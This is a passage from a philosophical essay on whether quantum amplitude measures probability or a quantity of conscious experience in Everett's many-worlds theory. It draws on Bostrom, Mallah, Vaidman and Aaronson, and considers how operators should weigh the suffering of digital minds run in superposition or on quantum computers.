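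Bostrom uses this to criticise Chalmers's fading-qualia argument. If only the quantity of Joe's experience decreased, and not its quality, Joe would be right that he sees red. This weakens the argument, but an opponent of Chalmers still has to explain why equally reliable chips should support less experience. In Bostrom's cases, the quantity changes because the parts become less reliable or less independent.

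For the same reason, his account doesn't support multiplying experience by squared amplitude. In the 90-to-10 state, both terms follow the program equally reliably, and each would still respond correctly to a different input. Bostrom also says that the strength of the current in his divided wires plays no computational role. By these standards, each branch contains one whole subject. The quantity of experience would fall only for a term so small that noise disrupted its transitions.

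Mallah reached a similar result and regarded it as a threat to Everett's theory. He measures a conscious computation by the largest number of independent implementations it has. They must be independent because even one switch can be mapped to a formal value in many ways. If the switch has $n$ possible strengths, $2^{n-1}$ lists of strengths include the actual one, and each list gives another mapping. Counting them all would make a mind with larger switches equivalent to a huge population. But if we exclude dependent mappings, the number may not depend on amplitude at all, and then Everett's theory predicts the wrong statistics.

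Mallah suggests two possible solutions. One is to cut every term into orthogonal pieces of equal size and make the pieces ever smaller. With pieces of squared length 0.001, the 90-to-10 state has 900 pieces in which the observer sees 5 and 100 in which the observer sees 10. Because squared lengths add, the ratio stays 9 to 1 as the pieces shrink. Mallah admits that he has little reason to choose equal pieces except that they give the right answer.

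The other relies on noise. If faint waves fill the space of possible arrangements, a stronger term can support more implementations before this noise drowns them out. But noise from other branches would be uneven. If an experimenter launched a rocket after one result and did nothing after the other, the rocket's branch would have fewer neighbours and less noise, so the launch would make that result more probable. Mallah therefore thinks this version fails. Uniform noise left over from the early universe would avoid the problem, but *Is the Born Rule Anthropically Determined?* (2014) objects that there is no independent reason to believe it exists.

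Whatever the right measure is, it needs a preferred basis, as OPUS' did. Mallah shows this with a person who is dead in one term and alive in another. Suppose the amount of experience in part of a state never depends on what other orthogonal parts are present. The state $|\text{dead}\rangle + |\text{alive}\rangle$ contains some experience, so adding $|\text{dead}\rangle - |\text{alive}\rangle$ to it can't remove any. But the sum is

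$$\big(|\text{dead}\rangle + |\text{alive}\rangle\big) + \big(|\text{dead}\rangle - |\text{alive}\rangle\big) = 2\,|\text{dead}\rangle ,$$

which contains none. The assumption can hold only for parts that one has chosen in a suitable basis.

The case for treating amplitude as a guide to probability is much stronger than the case for treating it as an amount of experience. Experiments support the probabilities, even if Everettians have to postulate them. Nothing in the definition of implementation makes a reliable run less of an implementation because its amplitude is small. The strongest argument for treating amplitude as an amount of experience comes from Bostrom's defence of Duplication. He says that measuring the temperature of space as 2.7 kelvin is evidence about the universe because, if 2.7 is correct, experiences of reading 2.7 are far more frequent than experiences of reading 3.1.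 In Everett's theory both readings occur, and only the weights make one more frequent. The physicist Don Page accepts this and says that experiences with greater weights "exist in some sense more".

### Weighing the welfare of superposed minds

Suppose the digital mind is content in the 90 per cent branch and in pain in the 10 per cent branch. Vaidman's rule is to care about future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. The pain then counts for a tenth of what it would if it were certain, just as a 10 per cent risk of pain would for someone who believes in collapse. Under this rule, an operator running programs in a data centre should therefore act the same way whether Everett or collapse is correct. The rule works in the same way for human beings.

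If we ignored the weights, an operator could delete the program in the 10 per cent branch and point out that every surviving subject is well. Vaidman discusses the human version, in which someone who believes in many worlds plays Russian roulette with a quantum trigger because only survivors will notice the result. He answers that the large measure of the worlds in which the player is dead is a good reason not to play.

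The disagreement about quantity matters most for a quantum computer. With 30 quantum bits of input, an operator could run one program on $2^{30}$ (about a billion) inputs at once. Suppose the program suffers on every input, and a record of the input keeps the runs independent. The whole run is as bad as one ordinary run if welfare is proportional to squared amplitude, but a billion times worse if each reliable term contains a whole subject. The operator can read only one result at the end, so they could not determine by observation which estimate was right. On the second view, a low amplitude gives no protection, because an operator who consulted a suffering mind with a total weight of one in a thousand would still have created at least one complete sufferer.

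Vaidman's rule doesn't settle this case, because he proposed it for an agent deciding how to treat its own successors. An operator who creates a billion different subjects is closer to someone deciding how many people to harm. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open the related question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

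Aaronson would say that the sealed machine contains no sufferers. He adds that an operator who can reverse everything that has happened to a program could undo its torture, and he doubts that it makes sense to speak of killing something that one can always restore. He denies that Schrödinger's experiment is cruel, because anyone able to show that the cat was in a superposition of alive and dead could also turn the dead state back into the living one. The cat would therefore never have been dead in the usual, irreversible sense.

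That argument is more convincing about death than about pain, because death matters largely for its permanence, while pain is bad while it lasts. One of Aaronson's readers, Daniel Freeman, imagined a sealed simulation of himself in conversation and couldn't see how it would feel different to the simulated version. Organizational invariance supports him, since the forward run has the same organization whether or not someone later reverses it. Freeman still agreed with Aaronson that running a reversible torture simulation is no worse than writing down its initial conditions. Someone who accepts organizational invariance can't agree with that, because written initial conditions don't implement anything.
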